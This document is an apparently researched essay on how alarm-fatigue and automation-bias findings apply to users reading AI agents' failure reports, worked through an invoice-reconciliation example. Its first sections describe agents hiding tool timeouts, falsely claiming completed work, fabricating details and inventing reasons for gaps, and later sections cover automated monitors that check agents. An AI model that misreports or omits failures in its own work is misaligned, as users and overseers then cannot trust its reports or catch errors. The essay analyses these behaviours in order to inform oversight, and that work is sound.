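# What Research on Alarms and Automation Says About How People Read AI Agents' Failure Reports

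## Failure reports, alarms and modes: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that uses tools over many steps to finish a task for a user. The tools are other software, such as a search engine, a file system, a database or a program that runs code. A user might ask an agent to fix a bug or go through a year of invoices, leave it alone for an hour, and come back to a message about the work. Some steps may have gone wrong. The agent's failure report is whatever it tells the user about steps that failed, that it skipped or that it only partly finished. The user has to decide how far to trust that report.

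Pilots, plant operators and nurses have long faced much the same decision about warning lights, control-room alarms and bedside monitors. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, counts more than fifty years of research on how people work with automation and traces its origins to aviation accidents. The fairly stable vocabulary of that research also fits agents, as long as we keep track of who is alerting whom.

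### How a tool failure becomes a sentence

For example, a bookkeeper might ask an agent to reconcile 200 invoices, which means comparing each one with its purchase order and listing any that do not match. The agent has a lookup tool that fetches purchase orders from the company's accounting database. The tool works for 186 invoices but times out on the other 14, meaning that no answer arrives within the allowed time.

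The model produces text and cannot open a database itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, with the name of the tool and the input, here an order number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls the code that runs the agent's tool calls the harness. The harness adds each result to the text that the model reads next. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes this loop and explains that a result can carry an error flag, which is important for failure reports. When a lookup fails, the developer's code can send back a short description of the error with the flag on, and the model continues from there. Reconciling 200 invoices one at a time takes at least 200 passes through this loop.

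Some errors never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a published standard for connecting models to outside software, distinguishes two kinds of error. A tool execution error, such as a date in the wrong format or a failure in the service behind the tool, comes back inside the result, and the standard recommends passing it to the model so that it can correct its request and retry. A protocol error, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, is a problem with the request itself, and passing it on is optional. The standard's developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". An agent might still notice that a result is missing, but it would have little basis for explaining why.

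Suppose all 14 timeouts reach the model. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) say an agent can then retry, switch to another tool, or revise the plan. Retrying makes sense for a timeout, which they treat as a passing fault, but much less sense for a refused permission, which will fail the same way every time. So the agent retries the 14 lookups, they fail again, and it moves on.

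A timeout also doesn't prove that a request failed, because the server may have finished the job before the connection dropped. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists this case as "timeout-after-dispatch". It hardly matters for a lookup, which changes nothing. If the agent had been paying the invoices, however, some of the 14 payments might have gone through, so the agent should report them as "unknown" rather than "failed".

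When the model stops calling tools, it writes to the user. In the simplest case, it restates the error directly, as in a sample from Anthropic's guide where it responds to a failed weather lookup by apologizing that the weather service is not available. After 200 lookups, errors are easier to lose. The timeouts may be thousands of lines back, and the harness may already have replaced the early history with a summary that the agent wrote, as happens in the long test projects in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The final message is then a summary of a summary, and a timeout appears in it only if the model includes it.

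The user often reads only the agent's final message. Jiang and colleagues call this message the reply, and they use "the agent's private context" for the tool calls, outputs and notes that the user has not seen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) sorts what an agent leaves behind into a plan, a log and a report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the log is the sequence of tool calls it executed, so a report can be checked against the log.

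### Four reports on the same run

Say that nine of the 186 invoices the agent did check fail to match their purchase orders. The agent could close the run with any of these messages:

- A clear statement of the gap: "I checked 186 of the 200 invoices, and nine do not match (first list). The lookup tool timed out on the other 14, and again when I retried. I have not checked those (second list)."
- A gap buried in a long log: three pages with a line for every step, among them "batch 4: lookup timeout x6, continuing" and "batch 11: lookup timeout x8, continuing", and then a table of nine mismatches.
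- Silence about the gap: "The reconciliation is complete. Nine invoices do not match their purchase orders; see the table."
- A false claim: "I checked all 200 invoices against their purchase orders. Nine do not match."

Only the clear statement lets the bookkeeper act immediately. The buried gap is accurate and contains the same fact, but the bookkeeper has to find the two lines and work out what they mean. Jiang and colleagues call an expression an "information gap" if the requester cannot interpret it from anything they have seen. "Batch 4" is one if the agent made up the batches along the way.

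The false claim is an overclaim, which is a statement that the agent did work its own record shows it did not do. This is narrower than hallucination, the usual word for a model's inventions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by what they are judged against. A hallucination is judged against the input or knowledge of the world, and an overclaim against the agent's own tool records, which are already in its context. Anthropic scores overclaims as "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists them as "overclaiming success". *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) separates claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records support. For example, the log contradicts "I checked all 200", while "The accounts are in order" would go further than the log supports but might be true.

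The tool's failure and the agent's misreport are separate events, and *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole test on that distinction. It classes "I checked all 200" as false success. If the agent also filled in an order amount for one of the 14, that would be fabricated detail. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of misreport, the unfaithful refusal, in which the agent admits the gap but invents a reason for it, such as "I do not have permission to view these 14 orders". The bookkeeper would then spend the afternoon asking for access rights when running the lookups again might have been enough. Agents do write these kinds of false reports, at rates that vary a good deal with the model, the prompt and the type of failure.

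### Hits, misses, false alarms and silent failures

An alert is any signal that something needs a person's attention, such as a tone, a light or a line of text. In the invoice run, the sentence about the 14 unchecked invoices is an alert. Researchers classify alerts by whether one was given and whether something actually needed attention, which gives four combinations.

| | The lookup failed | The lookup worked |
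|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a failure | Hit: the bookkeeper learns that invoice 31 is unchecked | False alarm: the agent lists invoice 57 as unchecked although its lookup went through |
| The agent reports no failure | Miss: invoice 31 timed out and the message leaves it out | Correct silence: there was nothing to report about invoice 58 |

The clear statement contains 14 hits. Silence and the false claim contain 14 misses each. The buried gap is hard to score because its alerts are strictly hits, since they appear in the text, but a bookkeeper who skips to the table learns no more from them than from misses.

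An alert can also be accurate but useless. "The lookup for invoice 12 timed out once and then worked" is true but requires no action. Hospital researchers call such alarms non-actionable and count them alongside false alarms when they study why staff stop responding.

The tool alerts the agent, and the agent then alerts the user, in this case the bookkeeper. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) examines the first step, specifically whether an agent treats a bad result as a problem and whether it reports a problem when the call succeeded. In the invoice run, the tool has done its part once 14 error flags are in the text given to the model. If the agent recognises them but leaves them out of its message, the information is lost in the second step.

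A silent failure is one that no alarm, message or report announces. The bookkeeper is left with 14 silent failures after either silence or the false claim, but the false claim also gives the bookkeeper a reason not to look for them. Kaynar and colleagues similarly say that someone downstream can recover from a loud, honest failure but not from a silent fabrication.

Failures can also be silent from the start. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a failure as silent when the call appears to succeed, the information returned is incomplete or otherwise not good enough for the task, and nothing adequately discloses this to the agent or the user. In their example, a service returns its first 1,000 records out of 10,000, and the agent presents them as "the records". Sethi and colleagues call such failures unsignalled, because the status still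 reads "ok". If the lookup tool had returned "ok" and an empty record for the 14 invoices, the agent might have concluded that no purchase orders existed and listed all 14 as suspicious. The bookkeeper would then have received 14 false alarms about suppliers and no report that the tool was broken.

Two more terms describe what the person does. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, as when the bookkeeper reads the clear statement and pulls up the 14 orders by hand. Reliance is assuming all is well when no alert sounds. For example, the bookkeeper approves, without opening them, the 177 invoices that the agent reported as matching. Both are behaviours and are distinct from trust, as Wickens says of dependence on automation generally. People will use a system they distrust if the workload or the boss leaves them no choice, and they will ignore one they trust if they enjoy doing the task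 themselves.

### Four ways of misreading a machine

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after exposure to many that did not matter. Researchers first studied it on hospital wards, where it still has no agreed definition. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, looked for one in 32 publications and proposed their own, which also includes sensory overload and emotional strain. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses starts its definition with sensory overload, according to *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*. A bookkeeper reading text is unlikely to experience sensory overload, so the weakened response is the part that could plausibly carry over to agents' reports.

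The term "alarm flood" comes from industrial control rooms and means more alerts in a short time than a person can read and act on. A flood can overwhelm someone on their first day at work. Alarm fatigue requires repeated exposure, but it can develop even if the alerts arrive one at a time.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. The classic studies used laboratory tasks in which people monitored an automated system while doing other work by hand. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* requires that monitoring fall below some normative rate and that failures result. A bookkeeper who spot-checks five invoices from an agent that is almost always right may be behaving sensibly, but one who checks none after several bad runs is complacent.

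Automation bias is letting a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. Researchers first observed it in cockpits and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two errors. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the automation did not detect it, as when the bookkeeper never learns of the 14 invoices that the report left out. In a commission error, the person follows the automation when it is wrong, for example by paying an invoice that the agent marked as matching although the paper order on the desk has a different amount.

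Complacency and automation bias overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, gives attention the central role in both. Wickens separates them by what people stop looking at. Complacent people stop watching the process, while biased people do what the automation recommends without looking at the data behind it. With an agent, both result in nobody opening the log.

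A mode is a setting or state that determines how a system responds to a given input, and mode confusion is acting on a wrong belief about which mode the system is in. Early research on mode errors concerned simple devices such as word processors, and the subject grew with highly automated airliner cockpits. The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* in *Behind Human Error* describes mode error as a breakdown between human and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

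An invoice agent might have one setting in which it drafts corrections and another in which it posts them to the ledger. Depending on the setting, the command "Fix the nine mismatches" produces either a list of proposed corrections or changes to the ledger. Cockpit automation can change mode without a command from the pilot, and an agent can do something similar. After the database times out, the agent might switch to last month's exported file and continue matching while the bookkeeper assumes it is still reading the live database.

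### Alerts during a run and reports after it

Most alarms in the older research interrupt people. For example, a monitor sounds while a nurse is busy with another patient, and the nurse has to decide at once whether to go. By contrast, a failure report goes unread until the user opens it.

Agents can do both. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. It also lets a tool hold a call open until the user supplies missing input, such as a user name. In the invoice run, the agent could stop after the third timeout and ask whether to wait, continue or give up. The bookkeeper could then call the IT department, and the remaining lookups might succeed. But this would interrupt the bookkeeper once, or 14 times if the agent asks every time, and the run would stop until somebody answers.

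A report read afterwards interrupts nobody, and the bookkeeper can go through it slowly with the log alongside. By then, though, every step that followed the failure has happened, and if the task included paying the invoices, the money has gone. The alert also has to compete with the results for space in a text whose order and wording the agent chose. A notification that pops up mid-run but sits unopened until evening works as a report, because the difference depends on when the person reads it.

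The absence of an alert also looks different in the two cases. On a ward, no alert means no sound. An agent sends a message at the end of its run whether or not anything went wrong, so when there is no alert, the bookkeeper still receives a page of finished work.

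## Four views on whether the findings apply to AI agents

Authors disagree about how far the research on alarms and automation applies to a bookkeeper reading an AI agent's message, and they take roughly four positions. Some think the findings carry over because the weak point is human attention. Others think agents are too unlike older machines for the comparison to hold. A third view is that much of what researchers call complacency is a reasonable way to spend one's time. A fourth is that programs should take over the checking. Few authors keep to one position, and some of the best arguments for each come from people who mostly defend another.

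### Attention is the weak point, so the findings carry over

This argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which looked at industrial plants that run a continuous process, with some examples from the flight deck. Many designers saw the human operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could. The operator still had to do whatever nobody knew how to automate, and also had two new jobs, checking that the automatic system was working and taking over when it wasn't. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

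Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long spell of only watching, the expert may handle the plant like a novice. Yet people take over only when something has already gone wrong, which is when they most need the skill. They also lack knowledge of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't get that time.

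Experiments going back to Mackworth (1950) suggested that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks, and operators stop watching equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

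Monitoring is harder when the computer makes decisions. The plant bought the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve the decisions if it was not good enough to make them.

Good automation can also hide a fault. If a controller keeps compensating for a slow leak, the reading stays steady until the controller can no longer compensate, and the operator sees no trend until it is too late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need operators to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

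Much of this applies to the invoice run with little adjustment. An agent that switches to last month's exported file when the database times out keeps working and masks the fault, as the controller does with the leak. A bookkeeper who has not matched an invoice by hand for a year will be slower to see that one looks odd. And if the agent gets 49 runs out of 50 right, the bookkeeper sees very few errors.

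Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* goes through Bainbridge's paper passage by passage and applies it to agents that do office work. The second half discusses the common practice of having a person approve an agent's plan before it runs. These plans are often more than 50 or 100 lines long, occasionally several hundred, and written in the same confident tone throughout. Most are fine, but now and then one contains a bad inference, for example around line 123, and the person misses it. Friedrichsen thinks this is probably the worst interface anyone could design for catching rare errors.

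The obvious objection is that a plant operator may have seconds to act, while a bookkeeper reviewing an agent's report has all afternoon. Friedrichsen raises this objection too, and concedes that anyone who borrows from Bainbridge should ask how tight the deadlines are. But companies buy agents for speed, and they lose that gain if reviewing the work takes as long as doing it. A bookkeeper with no emergency may therefore still be short of time, with four more agent reports to approve before lunch.

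Accidents also provide evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The paper's closest case to the bookkeeper's involves ordinary accounting software, not AI. Faults in the UK Post Office's software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. People accepted the software's figures even though this meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft at once.

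These cases involve very different machines, which is some reason to think the common factor is human. But Kahn and colleagues chose them because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often that happens. One of their comparisons also suggests that attention doesn't explain everything. They find that the US Army's training and procedures for its Patriot missile system leaned towards trusting the machine, while the US Navy's for its AEGIS combat system leaned towards trusting the human. An organisation can therefore push its people either way, and in the AEGIS case bias against the automation did the harm.

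Better technology alone does not seem to solve the problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a thirtieth-anniversary review of *The ironies*, covered three fields that depend heavily on technology. It found that machines had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report with authors from universities, companies and civil society, is more hopeful. It argues that safety-critical industries have shown that detecting failures reduces harm, and that agent developers can build on what those industries learned.

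### Agents are too different for the comparison to work

To set up an alarm, somebody decides in advance that a pressure above a certain value matters, connects a sensor to a horn, and teaches the crew what the horn means. Much of what we know about how people treat alarms assumes something like that arrangement, and AI agents have very little of it.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, state several of the differences. Traditional automated systems have a fixed set of possible actions and follow workflows that somebody laid down beforehand. Agents interpret vague instructions in ordinary language, and so have far more say in how the task gets done. They also determine how to report their actions and results to the user. With a few more differences added, the list looks like this:

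| | Plant or cockpit automation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A setting, such as a target temperature or altitude | A request, such as "reconcile these invoices" |
| Possible states | A fixed set that a manual can list | No fixed set; the agent may write new code or pick another tool halfway through |
| What counts as failure | Usually a reading outside known limits | Often a judgement, such as whether last month's file was an acceptable substitute |
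| Form of the report | A tone, light or code with one meaning | Prose, with the agent's choice of order, emphasis and omissions |
| Source of the report | Usually a sensor and alarm that do not do the work themselves | The same model that did the work |
| Users | Trained crews, many of whom practise failures in simulators | Anyone with an account |
| Time to respond | Sometimes seconds | Often hours, unless the agent has already done something irreversible |

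Perhaps the most serious of these is the source of the report, because an agent, unlike a smoke detector, can write a reassuring account of a failure. Bainbridge passed on a suggestion that plants should show the main process information on directly wired displays and use software only for the detail, so that operators have one view that doesn't depend on the computer. The bookkeeper's nearest equivalent is the log, since agents sometimes overclaim in the final message.

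Training also matters, because agents need direction as well as supervision. Someone has to tell them what to do, what to leave alone and which piece to take first. Friedrichsen compares this to managing people, says Bainbridge's operators had no such task, and has yet to see anyone receive management training before being left alone with a group of agents.

Mittal and colleagues also have evidence that agents fail in ways older research never named. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find the 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. These posts contained 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. When they searched for research on each category, the closest established term for nine of them came from outside the study of AI agents, such as "mode error" from aviation. They found no agreed term for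 three others. One of these, an agent that keeps running without making progress, was the most common complaint, at 15.4% of the failures. A user of the coding tool Cursor described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

Reddit is a poor place to measure rates, because people post about what annoys them and these communities lean heavily towards coding. Mittal and colleagues used it only to find out what kinds of failure exist. They also see value in the older work, suggesting that methods from fields such as aviation could give research on agents a head start, and they don't say that its findings don't apply.

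*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) is harder to classify. The report, published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology lab that was testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and passed. The lead researcher, called Ryo in the report, described it as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An alarm that checked the output would have stayed silent even though it was working correctly.

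The fly case supports the idea that agents are different, and Passi and Singh say that overseeing them is more demanding than overseeing many earlier automated systems, because users let an agent decide what procedure to follow as well as carry it out. But they agree with Bainbridge that a system which nearly always works is harder to oversee than one that often fails, because people grow complacent. They object to making the user the safety mechanism. In their account, attention alone is not enough, because a user can step in usefully only with enough knowledge of the system, a view of what it did and control over it. Companies that build agents have to provide usable records and controls, and organisations that deploy them, such as the bookkeeper's employer, have to provide time, training and authority.

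Someone who agrees with Bainbridge could accept every row of the table and still argue that the findings apply to AI agents, because the table describes machines and the half-hour limit on attention describes people. I think this argument holds for the mechanisms the research identified but not for its numbers.

 

A control-room finding such as "people read less carefully when nothing ever goes wrong" can plausibly apply to people reading an AI agent's messages. But the response rate for bedside alarm tones is very little help in predicting how many users will read the third paragraph of a message.

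### Light checking is often sensible

Both sides so far assume that a person who misses a failure should have been watching more closely. Moray and Inagaki (2000) disputed this in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, arguing that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when the real fault may be poor system design.

Their argument relies on an imaginary ideal monitor, who can look at only one instrument at a time but works out how often each one deserves a look and looks exactly that often. Even this monitor will miss some failures that come and go between looks. If a warning light shows for four seconds at a random moment and the best schedule allows one glance every ten seconds, the ideal monitor misses six warnings in ten. So a missed failure alone doesn't show that a person was complacent. A researcher also has to show that the person checked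 less often than the ideal monitor would have.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model rates how efficient each way of dividing attention is, and its optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. By this measure, people in earlier experiments whose automation was constantly reliable monitored less efficiently, but they improved with time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

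For an agent's report, a simpler calculation will do. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the run contains a failure the report hides
- *d*, the chance that a check finds the failure if it is there
- *L*, the loss the user avoids by finding it
- *c*, the cost of the check

A user who doesn't check loses *p* × *L* on average. A user who does check pays *c* every time, and still suffers the loss when the failure is there and the check misses it, so the average cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

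*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which simplifies to ***p* × *d* × *L* > *c***.

Now suppose the agent reports that the reconciliation is complete, with nine mismatches, and doesn't mention the 14 timeouts. The bookkeeper could spend five minutes searching the log for errors, which costs $3 at $36 an hour. Assume the search finds a hidden gap nine times in ten. Nine of the 186 invoices the agent checked were mismatched, so the other 14 should contain about 0.7 of a mismatch. If a mismatch costs the firm $300 on average, *L* is about $200. If one run in 20 has a hidden gap like this, the search saves an expected 0.05 × 0.9 × $200 = $9, so the bookkeeper should do it. If only one run in 100 does, the search saves an expected $1.80, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is one run in 60.

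The value of checking depends heavily on the kind of check. Instead of opening the log, the bookkeeper might compare five random invoices with their purchase orders by hand, which takes 15 minutes and costs $9. An invoice that the agent skipped will usually match anyway, so the bookkeeper would find a problem only by picking one that was both skipped and mismatched. The chance of that in five tries is under 2%, too low to justify the cost even if the bookkeeper were certain that the run had a gap. If the agent matched invoices badly throughout, with one match in ten wrong, the same five checks would expose a problem about 41% of the time.

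Reading logs can be expensive too. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, or $18 of the bookkeeper's time, so a full read is worth the money only if more than one run in ten has a hidden gap.

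The stakes can outweigh all of this. Partnership on AI lists how serious an agent's actions are and how easily they can be undone among the factors that decide how much monitoring it needs, and it classes financial transactions as irreversible. Suppose the agent also pays the invoices, and a hidden timeout makes it send a $2,000 payment twice and the duplicate is never recovered. The five-minute search then pays for itself if this would happen in one run in 600.

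The rule also casts some doubt on a standard finding. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. But a busy person gives up more by stopping to check, so *c* is higher and the rule prescribes fewer checks. A drop in monitoring under load could therefore be complacency or good sense, and only the size of the drop can show which.

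But users do not know *p* and can learn it only by checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 60 hides a gap, the bookkeeper would need about 180 clean log searches in a row, or 15 hours of work, even if the searches caught every gap. By then the company may have switched to a new model with a different failure rate.

Users' memories are a poor substitute. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure. When the same people read concrete scenarios, they recognised failures in all 23 categories. What they recalled unaided had almost no correlation with what they had experienced (−0.06). They also expected the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. Because these ratings are of written scenarios, they measure what users expect to miss, not what they do miss, but they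 suggest that everyday experience gives a poor estimate of *p* when *L* is large.

Good luck makes people's estimates of risk less accurate. Aerossurance describes a near miss with a train close to Doncaster in 2015. A track team had walked back from a job while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so after lunch they assumed, mostly on the evidence of that one walk, that it would be safe to do it again.

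The rule is therefore more useful for identifying what a user needs to know than for excusing a user who doesn't know it. It supports checking at random, and more often at first, when the user learns the most from each check, but it doesn't support reading every log indefinitely.

### Programs should do the checking

If the time and effort a check takes decide whether it is worthwhile, the natural response is to make checks nearly effortless. A short script could count the purchase orders that the agent requested and the ones that came back, then print "14 of 200 lookups returned nothing" above the agent's message, whatever the agent wrote. The script would not become less reliable after half an hour, as a person's attention might. Bainbridge herself thought that monitoring for rare faults had to be automatic, and that a computer able to work out the correct values should also do the monitoring.

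Partnership on AI makes the fullest case for automated monitoring. Its report calls for monitoring that follows an agent's actions as they happen, flags anomalies, and either halts the run or brings in a person. It recommends controls before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. In the invoice run, a script that counts lookups is enough to find missing ones. Judging whether last month's file was an acceptable substitute would probably require another language model to compare the log with the report. Anthropic has tested this kind of arrangement by comparing human and automated approval of agents' actions.

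Automated checkers miss things too. Partnership on AI acknowledges that a poorly calibrated monitor may either overwhelm people or let critical failures through, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. People may also rely too heavily on the checker. Suppose the bookkeeper catches nine in ten hidden gaps by searching the log, and the firm adds a program that catches seven in ten. If the two work independently, only three gaps in 100 get past both. If the bookkeeper stops searching because of the program, 30 in 100 get through, three times as many as before the firm added it.

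The bookkeeper may even have good reason to stop reading the log. Suppose one run in 20 hides a gap and the program catches nine gaps in ten. When the program raises no alert, the chance of a hidden gap drops to about one in 190, well below the break-even point of one in 60. But if an update breaks the program, the risk returns to one in 20 and the screen looks the same as before. Bainbridge asked who would notice a broken alarm, and Friedrichsen considers it almost certain that a failure in an agent's error detector would go unnoticed. For rare events that need a quick response, Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms", if necessary. That helps, but each extra layer can also fail unnoticed.

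Advocates of automated checking can reply that the comparison should be with real people, who also fail quietly, mostly without anyone measuring how often. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle who does the checking. Having a second program read the log is different from asking the agent to explain itself. Passi and Singh regard an agent's own account of its reasoning as poor audit evidence, because such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

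### Where the views part

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and experiments can settle at least some of them.

If attention is the limit, a user who sees the same alert every day, such as "lookup timeout, continuing", should gradually stop noticing it, even on the day it matters. If users instead weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they are right to ignore messages that never matter, and studies should measure whether they start reading again when the stakes rise. Nobody disputes that unannounced failures are hard to find, but there is disagreement about how often people find them unprompted, which is the *d* in the rule.

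Confident reports raise a different problem, because a fluent page of finished work may lower the reader's estimate of *p* without containing any evidence about it. Even a user who follows the rule faithfully will then check too little. The differences in the table matter most for mode confusion. A cockpit has a list of modes that a pilot could in principle learn, but an agent that changes its approach halfway through a task may cause the same confusion with no such list.

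The reporter's honesty has the least precedent in research on alarms and automation. Alarm designers worry about sensors that fail, but an agent's user has to worry that the agent will leave out or contradict a correct sensor reading. How much the user can gain from reading the agent's message depends on how often this happens and whether a prompt or a better model reduces it.

The four positions also lead to different remedies. Someone who blames attention will want fewer and clearer alerts, and practice at taking over. Someone who thinks agents are new will want to retest every remedy borrowed from alarm and automation research before relying on it. Someone who thinks checking takes too much effort will want logs that a person can search in one minute instead of five. Someone who favours automated review will want a second program to do the checking, and a person responsible for finding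 out whether that program still works.

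## Do people stop heeding alerts that are usually unimportant?

People respond more slowly to alerts that are usually unimportant, and researchers can produce this effect in a laboratory in under an hour. The evidence from workplaces is more mixed. Nurses and air traffic controllers get many alerts that don't matter, yet they often respond promptly to the ones that do, apparently because they know things about the patient or the aircraft that the alert leaves out. Users of an AI agent did much worse in one large test, where most of them approved a command they could have recognised as dangerous by reading it.

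### Why most alerts about rare failures are false

Suppose a program monitors an agent's steps and raises an alert whenever a step seems to have failed. It catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of the steps that went fine. If 1% of steps fail, then 10,000 steps include 100 failures, and the program catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 steps that went fine, which adds 495 false alerts. The user gets 590 alerts, and only about one in six is real.

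Good steps outnumber failed ones by 99 to one, so a small error rate on the good steps produces more alerts than the failures do. If *r* is the share of steps that fail, *h* the share of failures the program catches and *f* the share of good steps it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = (*h* × *r*) / (*h* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)).

Researchers call this the positive predictive value of an alert. With the same detector, it changes enormously with the failure rate:

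| Steps that fail | Real alerts per 10,000 steps | False alarms per 10,000 steps | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | two in three |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | one in six |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 500 | one in 54 |
| 0.01% | 0.95 | 500 | one in 527 |

Alerts therefore become less believable as the agent improves, unless someone adjusts the detector. If a new model cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% and the detector stays the same, the user gets 509 alerts instead of 590, and about 500 of the 509 are false.

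Catching more failures barely raises the share of alerts that are real. In the 1% case, a detector that caught all 100 failures would raise it from 16% to 17%, while cutting the wrong alerts from 5% of good steps to 1% would raise it to 49%.

The same detector is very reliable when it raises no alert. In the 1% case, it raises no alert on 9,410 steps, and only five of those failed. This means 99.95% of its silences are correct, a share researchers call the negative predictive value. A user could therefore have good reason to doubt every alert from this program and still trust it when it raises none.

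In the bookkeeper's run of 200 invoices, a 1% failure rate means two failed lookups. The program would probably flag both, along with about ten lookups that had worked. A bookkeeper who checked all 12 purchase orders by hand would find nothing wrong with ten of them, and the same would happen on the next run.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Of these, 1,154,201 concerned the heart's rhythm, 612,927 a vital sign outside its limits, and 791,632 a technical problem such as a loose sensor. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. There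 were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 of the alarms against the full recordings. These were all the alarms for six types of heart rhythm that the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud, and 88.8% were false. Some of the false alarms came from ordinary movements, such as brushing teeth, which can produce a trace that looks like a dangerous rhythm.

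A single patient with an unusually weak signal on most of the heart recordings accounted for 45.2% of the checked alarms, so the overall false-alarm rate partly reflects that patient. Even if every one of that patient's alarms was false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

The false alarm rate also varied a lot among the six types, so a nurse would be wrong to treat them all alike. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a heart rhythm that is usually fatal without treatment, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm.

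Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm, and the guideline the hospital followed calls for treating it if it lasts 30 seconds. One patient had an implanted device that stopped each episode. In the other patients, the monitors correctly detected the rhythm 168 times. Twelve of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, and all 12 were life-threatening. Including false alarms, roughly one in 300 alarms for this rhythm was for an episode that long.

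Drew and colleagues find it unsurprising that staff ignore alarms when only one in ten signals a true arrhythmia, and they call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon. They mention a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Their study counted alarms but did not time anyone's response.

### How quickly nurses respond

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) reports on nurses' response times at a children's hospital. Up to six small cameras in patients' rooms recorded 36 nurses over 210 hours, with half the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Only 12.9% of the alarms for medical conditions in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward, required action.

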